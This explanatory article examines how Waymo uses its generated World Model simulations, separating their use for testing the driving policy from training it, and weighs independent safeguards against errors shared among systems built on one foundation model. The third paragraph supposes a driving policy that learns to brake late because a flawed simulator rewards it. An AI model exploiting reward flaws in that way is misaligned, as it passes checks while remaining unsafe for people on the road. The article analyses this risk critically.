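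Waymo presents these simulations mainly as preparation for rare events and as a more rigorous safety benchmark. A benchmark measures how the driving software responds without changing it, as training would. Waymo's announcement describes its driver "mastering complex scenarios" in virtual worlds, which suggests training, but it doesn't explain whether Waymo uses the World Model's output to update the driving policy. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) goes further and describes the generated worlds as places for the driving technology to train.

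Waymo trains its driver in simulation. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), which Waymo published two months before announcing the World Model, describes two loops. In one, the driver learns in a simulator through reinforcement learning, and another system, the Critic, helps provide feedback. In the other, the Critic finds poor driving in recordings from the road, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the driver to learn from. Waymo then tests the changes in simulation before deciding whether to put them on the road. The World Model may well supply scenes for both training and testing, but these accounts confirm only its use in testing.

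Errors in the simulator affect testing and training differently. If simulated cars stop too easily on wet roads, a driving policy that brakes too late may pass a test it should fail. A policy trained in that simulator may learn to brake late because doing so earns a higher reward. Repeated testing can have a milder version of the same effect, since engineers are more likely to keep changes that pass.

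Testing is more informative when it doesn't share the training system's errors. At Waymo, the driver, simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they could make some of the same errors. Waymo has other safeguards, including a separate system in the car that checks planned movements, and it continues to learn from real driving. Waymo also says simulation can't reproduce every situation its cars encounter on the road.

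Rare events are the most useful to simulate and the hardest to check. A generated tornado can show whether the driver recognises the danger and tries to avoid it, but it is much weaker evidence of how the car would handle in the wind, because there are few recordings to compare the prediction with.

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That record reflects the whole system, including its sensors, maps, safety checks and years of real data. Measuring the World Model's contribution would require comparing driving systems developed with and without it, and the announcement doesn't include such a comparison.
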